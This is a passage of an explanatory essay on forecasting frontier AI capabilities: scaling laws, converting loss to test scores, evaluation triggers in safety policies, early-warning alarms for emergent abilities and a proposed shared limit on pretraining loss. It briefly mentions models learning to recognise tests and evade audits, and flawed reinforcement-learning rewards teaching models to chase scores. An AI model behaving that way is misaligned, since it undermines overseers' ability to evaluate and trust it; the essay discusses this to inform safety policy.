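The team then tried a harder case, a model with 129 billion parameters that uses only 16 billion of them per token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Percy Liang, 2026) reports that the team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before launch and that the finished run had a lower loss. That is a good result for engineers, but it is less reassuring for anyone forecasting dangerous abilities, because the forecast underestimated the model.

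A scaling law holds only for models trained in much the same way. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that different model families follow different curves, although one model from a new family, combined with another family's curve, is sometimes enough for an accurate estimate. The formula also assumes that the model is trained on each piece of text about once. If a developer runs short of fresh text and repeats what it has, a larger model can start to memorise the text, and its loss on new text can rise. The formula cannot represent this because its predicted loss always falls as the model grows.

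### From loss to a test score

A test score can't go below zero or above 100%, so a plot of scores against loss is usually S-shaped. To extend the curve, forecasters convert each score *s* to a logit, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which turns the most common S-curve into a straight line. They extend the line and convert the result back to a score.

Suppose a developer's small models score 10% at a loss of 2.0 and 30% at a loss of 1.9, on a test where guessing earns nothing:

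| Loss | Logit | Score | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | −2.20 | 10% | Measured |
| 1.9 | −0.85 | 30% | Measured |
| 1.85 | −0.17 | 46% | Predicted |
| 1.8 | 0.50 | 62% | Predicted |

The logit rises by 1.35 between the two measured scores. Adding another 1.35 gives 0.50, which converts to a score of 62%. If the loss falls only to 1.85, the logit rises by half as much and the score is 46%, so an error of less than 3% in the loss lowers the score by 16 percentage points.

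Errors of this size can come from small mistakes in the scaling law. Suppose *E* is 1.0 and the developer has forecast the loss of 1.8 from runs a thousand times smaller, with an α of 0.05. If the true α is 0.045, the loss will be about 1.83 and the score 53%. With a loss forecast as accurate as Marin's, the error in the score would be only about one point, and the S-curve would be the bigger concern.

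Any two measurements fit a straight line exactly, so they can't be used to check whether a straight line was the right choice. If a tenth of the questions have faulty answer keys, for example, no model can score much above 90%. With a ceiling of 90%, the same two measurements predict 60% at a loss of 1.8. The gap between the two curves is wider at a loss of 1.7, where the prediction is 80% with the ceiling and 86% without it.

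On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses averages 25%, so a score of 30% is only one-fifteenth of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Many small models score in this range, where a few lucky answers can change the slope of the curve.

### GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI used a scaling law with an irreducible term and measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The prediction was highly accurate. The company made it shortly after the run started, without looking at any partial results, so it was a true forecast but came too late to affect the decision to start training.

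OpenAI also used small runs, with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, to predict how well GPT-4 would write short Python programs on a benchmark called HumanEval. For each problem, it estimated the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that solve it. OpenAI found that the average of −ln(pass rate) fell with compute as a power law, as the reducible loss did. The company set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended, using only information from before the run.

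The report shows the results for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems. But the method needs a measurable pass rate, so OpenAI restricted it to problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. It therefore could not be used to forecast a dangerous skill that small models lack altogether.

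The report also gives an example of a task on which this kind of extrapolation would have failed. In "hindsight neglect", a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in all the examples the model sees first, good bets win and bad bets lose. The model then gets a case where the outcome doesn't match the quality of the bet, such as someone losing a bet that had a 90% chance of winning $50 and a 10% chance of losing $5. The bet was worth taking, but a model that has learned to go by the outcome will answer that it was not.

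Larger models did worse on one task than smaller ones, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecaster who extended the earlier results would have predicted a poor score for GPT-4. If the task had been a step in building a weapon, that forecast would have been falsely reassuring.

OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

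### Model ladders

In 2024, researchers carried out the two steps using a "ladder" of small models. They fitted both curves to the ladder's results and predicted the accuracy of two larger models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training the ladder took only 1% of the compute used for the larger models.

The researchers tried this on eight multiple-choice tasks. On four of them, the predictions for both models were within 2 points of the actual scores. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. Scores on many of these four tasks vary more from one measurement to the next. Predictions also tended to get worse when the researchers trained fewer small models.

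An error of 2 points is good enough for most purposes. An error of 7 points can be a serious problem near a cutoff. With a forecast of 0.75 and a cutoff of 0.80, for example, the developer would know very little about whether the model will score above or below the cutoff. The developer can often tell beforehand whether a test is likely to have the smaller or larger error by measuring the same small model several times and looking at the spread.

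### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Forecasting is difficult partly because of how multiple-choice tests convert a model's probabilities into scores. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this calculation step by step on twelve benchmarks, using five model families with no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

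In a hypothetical example, a small model answering a multiple-choice question gives the right answer a probability of 2% and three wrong answers 1% each, with the rest going to words that aren't among the options. It picks the right answer and is marked correct. A larger model gives the right answer 4%, one wrong answer 5%, and the other two 0.5% each. The probability of the right answer has doubled, as a scaling law might predict, but the larger model picks the wrong answer and is marked wrong. To predict the mark, a forecaster also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers change.

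Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely models' results on each question in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, correlated with their compute. The correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the result was the log probability of the right answer, but for only 40% when it was the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options. Scoring answers as simply right or wrong lowered the correlations further. Using the Brier score instead of accuracy did not restore them, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

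This analysis used existing models and looked at single questions. Averaging over many questions cancels some of the noise. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* applied compute-based predictions to past results on two large collections of tasks, BIG-Bench and MMLU. Overall performance was moderately predictable. Results on individual tasks were less predictable, though the method still beat a simple average for each task. This limits the use of such forecasts for safety, because a developer usually wants to know about a particular skill, such as designing a virus, and an average over fifty subjects is a poor substitute.

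The format of the questions also affects how well compute predicts a model's loss. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, tried three formats on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. When the model answered with a letter, compute explained only 28% of the variation in loss on the answers, and the best accuracy was 82.0%. When the model had to supply the text of the answer, compute explained 68%, but the best accuracy fell to 57.7%. In a mixed format, the model chose from the options but the researchers scored the probability of the whole answer. Compute then explained 61% of the variation, and the best accuracy was 81.3%.

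With this format, Held and colleagues could predict MMLU accuracy in two steps. They fitted the first curve to their own small runs, added their own 8-billion-parameter model to fit the second, and checked the result on Llama 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2. Those models already existed, so the check used unseen data but was not a forecast made in advance. Still, it suggests that some of the unpredictability comes from how people build tests, and that a developer can remove that part before making a forecast.

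*Predicting emergent abilities with infinite resolution evaluation* suggests that some skills seem to appear suddenly only because the tests are too coarse to detect early progress. If a small model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a test with 20 attempts will give it a zero 98% of the time. With 10,000 attempts, it would probably succeed about ten times, which would give the developer a success rate to use in its forecast. This works well for code, which a computer can check, but nobody can run 10,000 laboratory trials with novices.

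Average loss can also hide progress in the areas that matter to a forecast. In one set of models trained by Held and colleagues, loss at 10¹⁸ FLOPs was 29% higher on humanities questions than on science and technology questions. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, by their fitted curves, the gap was only about 3%. A forecaster who measured the smallest models and assumed a constant gap would have badly mispredicted loss on the humanities questions. The researchers also measured how likely models were to give answers associated with various AI risks. Answers related to capability and influence became more likely during pretraining but adversarial ones did not, so a forecast for one risk can't be used for another.

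*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict scores instead of fitting a fixed curve. The network uses the accuracy so far and the losses on individual tokens to try to recover information lost in the average loss. The method needs part of the target model's own training record, so it is more useful once a run is under way.

### Predicting the score directly

Some researchers would drop the intermediate step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that errors in the predicted loss grow when the forecaster converts it to a score. Meta used the two-step method for its Llama 3 models, so this is a criticism of standard practice. The researchers, at Apple, propose a direct link between compute and the score *Q*:

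−ln *Q* = *A*/*C*^α

*A* and α have different values for each test. On multiple-choice tests, *Q* is the score minus the score expected from guessing. The formula is similar to the one OpenAI used for coding problems.

The team ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the curves to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, then used them to predict scores on twelve benchmarks for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 points for two versions of the two-step method. In one comparison on ARC-Challenge, a two-step curve fitted the smaller models better than a more complicated direct curve did but predicted the larger ones worse, so a close fit to past results is weak evidence of a good forecast.

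This result and that of Schaeffer and colleagues can both be right, despite the apparent conflict, because the studies measured different things. Schaeffer and colleagues tracked single questions over the whole range of compute, while Krajewski and colleagues predicted average scores on whole tests, over a modest distance, and left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. Krajewski and colleagues say that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from test to test, and that the curves can be brittle below it.

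The two methods can give different forecasts. In the earlier example, if *E* is 1.0 and α is 0.05, the model with a loss of 1.9 used about 8 times the compute of the one with a loss of 2.0, and reaching 1.8 takes about 10.5 times the compute used to reach 1.9. The direct law, fitted to the same scores of 10% and 30%, then predicts 56% instead of 62%. Two measurements are not enough to choose between these forecasts, so a sensible forecaster would report a range that covers both.

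Krajewski and colleagues extended their law to models that get several attempts at a coding problem, with an average error of 2.8 points on the runs they had held back. This could be useful for forecasting hacking ability, since an attacker can often try again. However, when they trained on ordinary web text without the added code and maths, scores on code and maths tests stayed near chance, so a forecast applies only to a particular mix of data. All their results come from pretrained models, and they don't give calibrated ranges for their predictions.

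Post-training is a large omission, given how much it can add. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) account for it by using scores from thousands of finished open models to estimate how high the best post-trained models get at each amount of pretraining compute. They fit an S-curve meant to have 98% of models below it, using a scoring rule that penalises a prediction that is too low 49 times as heavily as one that is too high. Safety forecasters want something similar, because they are more concerned with what a skilled team could get out of a model than with what a typical team could.

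Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curves last by fitting them to one period's models and checking them on the next period's. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 points of 98%. On difficult maths problems, more new models than expected scored above the curve, especially at first.

Maths scores also rose fast among models of a fixed size. The same study separately estimated that the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. These estimates hold the number of parameters constant but not the training compute, so they don't show how far the compute curve moved. But some new models scored above the old curve in maths, so a developer relying on it would have underestimated the best of them.

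Another limit of the study is that Zhang and colleagues checked their curves only within the range of compute they had already seen, to avoid extrapolation. They therefore tested whether a curve holds up over time, but a developer planning its largest run also needs to know whether it holds at higher compute. They also fitted a curve to frontier models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but didn't use it to predict the scores of new models.

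### Which results were forecasts

Most of these studies test a method on models that already exist. The researchers set aside the largest models, fit a curve to the rest and check how well it predicts the results of the largest ones. This is a reasonable test, but it is easier than forecasting because the researchers can try several formulas and publish the one that works. Krajewski and colleagues, for example, noticed the pattern behind their formula while exploring their data.

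| Work | Largest target | When the prediction came |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, loss | GPT-4, a frontier model in 2023 | Just after the run began |
| OpenAI, coding | GPT-4 | Before training ended, from information available before it began |
| Model ladder | 13 billion parameters | Published together with the results |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | No forecast, an analysis of existing models |
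| Held and colleagues | Existing open models | After the models' release |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 17 billion parameters | After the runs, with the largest held back |
| Marin, Delphi loss | 25 billion parameters | Registered in advance |
| Liang, loss of the later Marin run | 129 billion parameters, 16 billion in use at a time | Before launch |
| Zhang and colleagues | Open models, with a fitted curve for frontier ones | After release, from earlier models' scores |

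OpenAI's predictions were the only ones made in advance about a frontier model, and of these, only the coding predictions concerned a skill. None of the forecasts registered in advance was about a dangerous capability. The case for using these methods in safety decisions therefore rests on the analogy that if developers can predict scores on coding problems, they may also be able to predict scores on virology questions. This is plausible if the virology test has many questions and small models already answer some of them correctly, but much less plausible for a long task with many steps, where a model may fail completely until it can do all of them.

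### What a forecast can settle before training

OpenAI argues in its report that having some idea of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. To use a forecast for these decisions, a developer needs a probability, which a single predicted score doesn't provide.

Suppose the developer has decided that the model with a predicted score of 62% will need stronger safeguards if it scores at least 70%. A score of 70% corresponds to a loss of about 1.77, compared with the forecast of 1.80. If errors in the developer's loss forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03, there is about a 20% chance that the loss will be that low. That is above the 10% threshold for building a safeguard that costs 1 unit and prevents 10 units of damage, so the developer should start building it. Doubts about the S-curve and post-training widen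 the range of possible scores, which in this case strengthens the argument for starting.

These methods are best suited to deciding the size of the run. In the same example, a developer that wanted to keep the score below 50% could limit the run to about 4 times the compute of the model with a loss of 1.9, instead of 10.5 times. This limit isn't necessarily safe, because post-training can raise the score. Scores rose about threefold after pretraining in *How2Everything*, and reinforcement learning has its own scaling behaviour. The developer can reduce this problem by fitting the S-curve to finished models, as Zhang and colleagues did, and by leaving a margin for better post-training.

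A thief can steal the weights during training, so the developer should choose the level of security before the run starts and base it on the upper end of the capability forecast. If the model turns out weaker than that, the developer has paid for protection too soon but will probably need it for the next model. If the model turns out stronger than the security was designed for and a thief takes the weights, the developer can't get them back.

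The developer has to filter training data before the run, so even an uncertain forecast may justify doing it. A filter on users' requests can be added later, but the developer may need to start building it before the run if building it will take longer than the run itself. Different risks can grow at different rates, so the developer needs separate forecasts for biology, hacking and loss of control, and may start work on one safeguard but not another.

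A developer should hold back a run because of a forecast only if there is a substantial chance that the model will need protection the developer can't have ready in time. Even then, a smaller run or a pause at an agreed point may be enough. Waiting costs less before the run starts than after, although idle chips still cost money. The forecast can inform this decision only if it is finished before the run's launch date, as it was for Marin's larger model.

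These methods give no forecast when the small models all score at chance, as happened to the Olmo team on some tests. Such scores don't show that the skill is far off, though a developer could easily read them that way. The developer should look for a more sensitive test, or ask subject experts for a probability and record that no curve supports it.

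## Forecasts and limits during training

Once a run has started, the developer can measure the model's loss and compare it with the forecast. Suppose the developer predicted a final loss of 1.80 and knows the model will need stronger safeguards at 1.77 or below. If the run is heading for 1.77, the developer should reconsider its decision about safeguards right away, while much of the run remains.

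A half-finished run is easy to misread, though. Developers usually shrink the model's updates towards the end of pretraining, which makes the loss drop faster. A snapshot from the middle of a long run therefore looks worse than a model whose whole run used the same compute. Comparing it with the same point in an earlier run on the same schedule is fairer. A developer can also copy a snapshot, finish the copy early with a short final phase and some light post-training, and test that while the main run continues. This takes extra compute, but raw snapshots often can't follow instructions well enough to take a dangerous-capability evaluation, and their scores can be far too low, as they were in *How2Everything*.

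Trials with experts or novices take weeks, so nobody can run them on every snapshot. Developers need a rule for when to test.

### Triggers by compute and by calendar

In its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised a full assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model qualified after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect.

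The adjustment for algorithms matters a great deal because a trigger based on raw compute could miss models that advance the frontier. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs each, and many used far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's disclosures, adds that these included models that advanced the frontier.

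OpenAI and Google DeepMind set different intervals in their first safety frameworks. The table shows how many tests each interval would give if effective compute grew 16-fold a year:

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Anthropic, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute before a new test | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| Tests a year at 16-fold growth | 4 | 2 | About 1.5 |
| Calendar trigger | None | 6 months of elicitation gains | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
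| Score at the next test, starting from 30% | 39% | 49% | 55% |

If effective compute grew sixteenfold a year, it would quadruple every six months on average, so Anthropic's two triggers for testing, a fourfold increase in effective compute and the passage of six months, would be met equally often. If it grew only fourfold a year, the compute trigger would lead to one test a year, while the calendar trigger would still lead to two.

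The last row continues the earlier example of a model that scored 30% at a loss of 1.9. With the same scaling law and S-curve, the score rises by about 19 points over a fourfold step. A developer that thinks the model becomes dangerous at 50% therefore needs a 19-point safety buffer and has to act at about 31%. The developer also needs some allowance for post-training, which these curves don't include. With OpenAI's shorter interval, the buffer would be only about 10 points, but the developer would have to run twice as many tests.

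In practice, effective compute increases in large steps from one model to the next. If a developer trains its next model in a single run with 16 times the effective compute of the last one, the run will pass the fourfold mark about a quarter of the way through. A developer that tests only finished models would miss the test due at that point. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, dealt with this by requiring a test after each fourfold increase, even in the middle of training.

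The 2025 policy also had a rule for a more urgent situation, in which a finished model crosses a capability threshold before the required security is in place. Anthropic would then monitor any model in pretraining and compare it with the finished one. If the new model was as capable or more so, the company would pause training until the security was ready. This rule is practical because it is easier to judge whether one model is stronger than another than to judge how dangerous either is. But the comparison has to account for the post-training that the new model has not yet had. A thief could do that post-training himself, so a raw snapshot may be worth stealing long before it looks as capable as the finished older model.

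All three companies have since rewritten their policies, but the numbers still help show what the tests must be able to do at a given interval.

### Forecasting a sudden ability

Regular tests work best when an ability grows steadily, but some abilities appear abruptly while the average loss falls smoothly. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when one such ability, induction, would appear in each training run. Induction is a simple form of copying. If B followed A earlier in a text, the model predicts B when A appears again. Researchers already knew that a component called a previous-token head, which looks back at the token just before the current one, tends to form first, so Howe used it as an early warning of induction.

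The main experiment used 30 tiny models, identical except for their random starting points, that learned an artificial language. They had two layers and an internal width of 256, which implies about a million parameters. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the run. An alarm based on the training loss ranked the runs just as well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, so it detected the change as it happened.

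Before training new models, Howe registered a fixed rule that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The rule was right in 10 of 10 runs with wider models and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

Howe tested for false alarms by training models that could not learn induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of them. Howe then designed a language to trigger false alarms, in which attending to the previous token is useful even without induction. With this language, the alarm went off in all 10 runs where induction was impossible. A stricter alarm, which also required some early improvement in copying, gave no false alarms in 20 such runs across the two kinds of language, and its median lead in the language designed to trigger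 false alarms was 1,900 steps. This is a good result, but the sample is small. An alarm with a true false-alarm rate of 14% would still give none in 20 runs about 5% of the time.

The fixed lead of 975 steps also did not hold when Howe changed the training settings. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the lead. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the onset of induction, and a forecast based on this proportion was right in all five runs at a new setting.

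This would probably not work for a frontier model. Even if the proportion carried over to a 90-day run, the alarm for a dangerous ability that appeared on day 60 would come around day 51. Nine days is enough time to test a snapshot or restrict access to the weights, but not to build a safeguard that takes months.

Howe also examined checkpoints from larger open models, including OLMo 2 and the Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. The component always formed before the ability. In OLMo 2, the component was present after 1 billion tokens, and the ability was first seen in a checkpoint at 21 billion. But each setup had only one run, and induction appeared at the same point in all the Pythia models, so these results couldn't show whether the alarm predicts differences between runs.

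The larger obstacle is that the method requires a known component to watch, and nobody has identified one that forms before a model becomes good at virology or hacking. The control runs would also be expensive, because a frontier developer would have to train large models that can't acquire the skill. And alarms can fail when the training recipe changes, as it does with nearly every new frontier model. In separate experiments on models that memorise their training examples long before they learn the general rule, Howe tuned an alarm on ordinary runs and got a median lead of 10,400 steps. When he applied such alarms to runs with altered training, the best-tuned alarm's lead collapsed.

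Howe's procedure is more valuable to developers than the alarm, because developers can ask anyone who proposes an early warning for a dangerous ability for its lead time, a sealed test, and a count of false alarms in training runs where the ability never appeared.

### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs forecasts of its own, because it can make a model far more capable without changing the pretraining loss. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits its results with an S-shaped curve:

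*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

Here *R* is the share of held-out problems that the model solves after *C* units of reinforcement-learning compute, and *R*₀ is the share it solved at the start. *A* is the ceiling that *R* approaches, *M* is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is.

The researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the earlier part of a run and successfully predicted how it would continue up to 100,000 GPU-hours. They also found that some design choices change the ceiling, while others mostly change how fast the model approaches it. A method that looks better in a short run can therefore end up worse in a long one, so a developer that chooses its method from short runs may misjudge the final model.

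The weak point is the ceiling, which is hard to estimate early. Here are two invented curves that both start at 20%:

| GPU-hours | Curve with a 70% ceiling | Curve with a 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 30% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 37% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 46% |
| 40,000 | 60% | 67% |

A developer that fitted a curve after 5,000 GPU-hours could not tell these apart, and ordinary noise would hide the difference at 10,000. By 40,000 they are 7 points apart. An early forecast should therefore give a range wide enough to cover several plausible ceilings, and the developer should update it each time the compute doubles.

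The curve also applies to only one training recipe and one kind of problem. The held-out problems resemble the ones the model practised on. Developers don't usually reward models for dangerous skills such as designing pathogens, so a forecaster has to guess how much of the gain in maths or coding will carry over to those skills. If the developer adds a new set of training tasks halfway through, the old curve may no longer apply, so this should trigger a new forecast, just as a rise in compute should.

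### A shared limit on pretraining loss

A single developer can use the triggers described so far to decide when to test. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that the whole industry could also use pretraining loss to decide when to stop. He published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of code from the company's codebase, and acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

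He reports the loss as log-perplexity, which is the same quantity. A model with a loss of 0.69 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the proposal. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best released model, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026.

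Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be and thinks developers may not yet be testing for them. He also expects models to become better at recognising tests and harder to audit. He therefore proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they have reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

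Pretraining loss is attractive for this purpose because it summarizes a wide range of abilities in one number and, unlike benchmark scores, doesn't reach a maximum. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning starts, earlier than they can measure most dangerous skills.

A loss figure doesn't show which abilities come with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. His remark appears in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a review of the proposal on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. It also applies to Pachocki's forecast that something important will happen in the next window, between 0.68 and 0.70. Nobody could score that forecast without a list of what would count as important.

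### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

The limit could matter soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR and found that the loss of released models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the faster rate, OpenAI would get from the unreleased model's 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. At the slower rate, it would take about 17 months to reach 0.70 and 28 to reach 0.68. The time left to build better monitoring before the window therefore depends on which rate continues.

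The sevenfold figure is uncertain; 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times. The simplest explanation is that pretraining got better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, treats the data as evidence against the common belief that pretraining had stopped improving. But the slow period also needs explaining. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, and concludes that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. If so, part of the sudden acceleration may come from OpenAI returning to pretraining after neglecting it.

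Some of the steeper drop in loss may also be an artefact of measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern about the graph's shape, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to put more text into each token, which raises the loss per token. That could have hidden some of the early progress and made the later drop look steeper. The switch can't explain why the trend changed in 2026, because it came almost two years earlier.

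Another possibility is that newer models are trained on more code, so that their loss on code falls faster than their general ability rises. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that open models' losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous set were strongly correlated, which is some evidence against this possibility. OpenAI's models could still be different.

Figures released on December 4 by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provide a rough check. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell at a rate of about 0.04 a year, to 0.225 for the company's best unreleased model in November. By this simple calculation, the pace roughly doubled, although 机器之心 describes the curve as steepening sharply. The two companies' figures use different data and can't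 be compared directly, but the change in pace within each company can. A sevenfold acceleration seems to be mainly an OpenAI result.

Broad measures of capability did not speed up as much, which is also puzzling. The best known of these measures is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On December 5, METR researchers suggested a possible explanation, which is that models differ in how well they use large numbers of output tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news item, notes that this is a hypothesis, published in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its usual reports.

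Capability may have risen fairly steadily while pretraining loss fell slowly and then quickly because the two measure different things. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts each token without reasoning first, while a capability index measures what a finished model can do after reasoning at length. On this explanation, OpenAI's models learned to use that reasoning much better in 2024 and 2025, which raised their capability while their loss barely moved. Better pretraining may then have become the main source of gains in 2026, which would have made the loss fall faster. The figures for individual OpenAI models fit the explanation for 2024 and 2025, but testing it for 2026 will take more data.

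### What a limit on loss would miss

Those same figures are the strongest argument against relying on loss alone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argues that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. The table uses the losses that OpenAI published and scores from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, as 机器之心 reports them. I​nvented cutoffs of 0.89 for loss and 140 for capability show what each measure would catch:

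| Model | Loss | Capability score | Loss below 0.89? | Capability above 140? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | No | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes | No |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had the same loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

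The warning about GPT-4.5 would still have had some use. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the much later GPT-5.5 had a similar loss. At the end of pretraining, a low loss can therefore give developers an early sign of what a model could become with more post-training, even if the first finished version is unimpressive.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He fitted the ECI scores of 19 open reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the result applies to closed models, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

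The true effect would probably be smaller. Developers under a cap would move money and staff from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so progress at a fixed loss would speed up. Ivanov's sample also contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the one-off jump that came when models first learned to reason at length. A limit on loss would not prevent another jump like that.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how they end the training run, add other objectives, or switch to a method that doesn't predict the next token. None of these changes has to weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. To look worse on a capability index, by contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

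*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns every Z a probability of zero, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but subtler ones would be harder to find, and it may be unclear whether a new training objective is an honest research choice or an evasion. The group suggests that auditors read the training code and data, and also train the model further to bring out abilities that the company has hidden. This further training is a form of elicitation, and the main attraction of using perplexity was that it seemed not to need elicitation.

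Different tokenizers make loss per token hard to compare between developers, even when everyone is honest. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If a model's total loss on a word is 1.8, its loss per token is 1.8 when the word is one token and 0.9 when it is two. A limit on loss per token would therefore make Anthropic look much closer to the limit than it is. Developers can fix this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily put together a shared test set.

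Pachocki himself raises a harder problem, which is that nobody knows the floor, or irreducible loss, on OpenAI's code, so nobody can be sure how much progress a given drop in loss represents. GPT-4o's loss was 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra's is 0.761. With a scaling exponent of 0.05 and a floor of zero, that drop equals a 31-fold increase in effective compute, or about two fourfold steps. With a floor of 0.5, it equals an increase of about 6,200-fold, or about six steps. A developer would fit the floor and the exponent together, which should narrow the range. But a limit that allows what looks like one modest step on the graph could still allow a very large increase in effective compute.

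### Would a limit make training safer?

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit could push developers towards the riskier method of applying much more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. Flawed rewards can teach a model bad habits, such as chasing a high score instead of doing the task properly. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in any one of them can have this effect.

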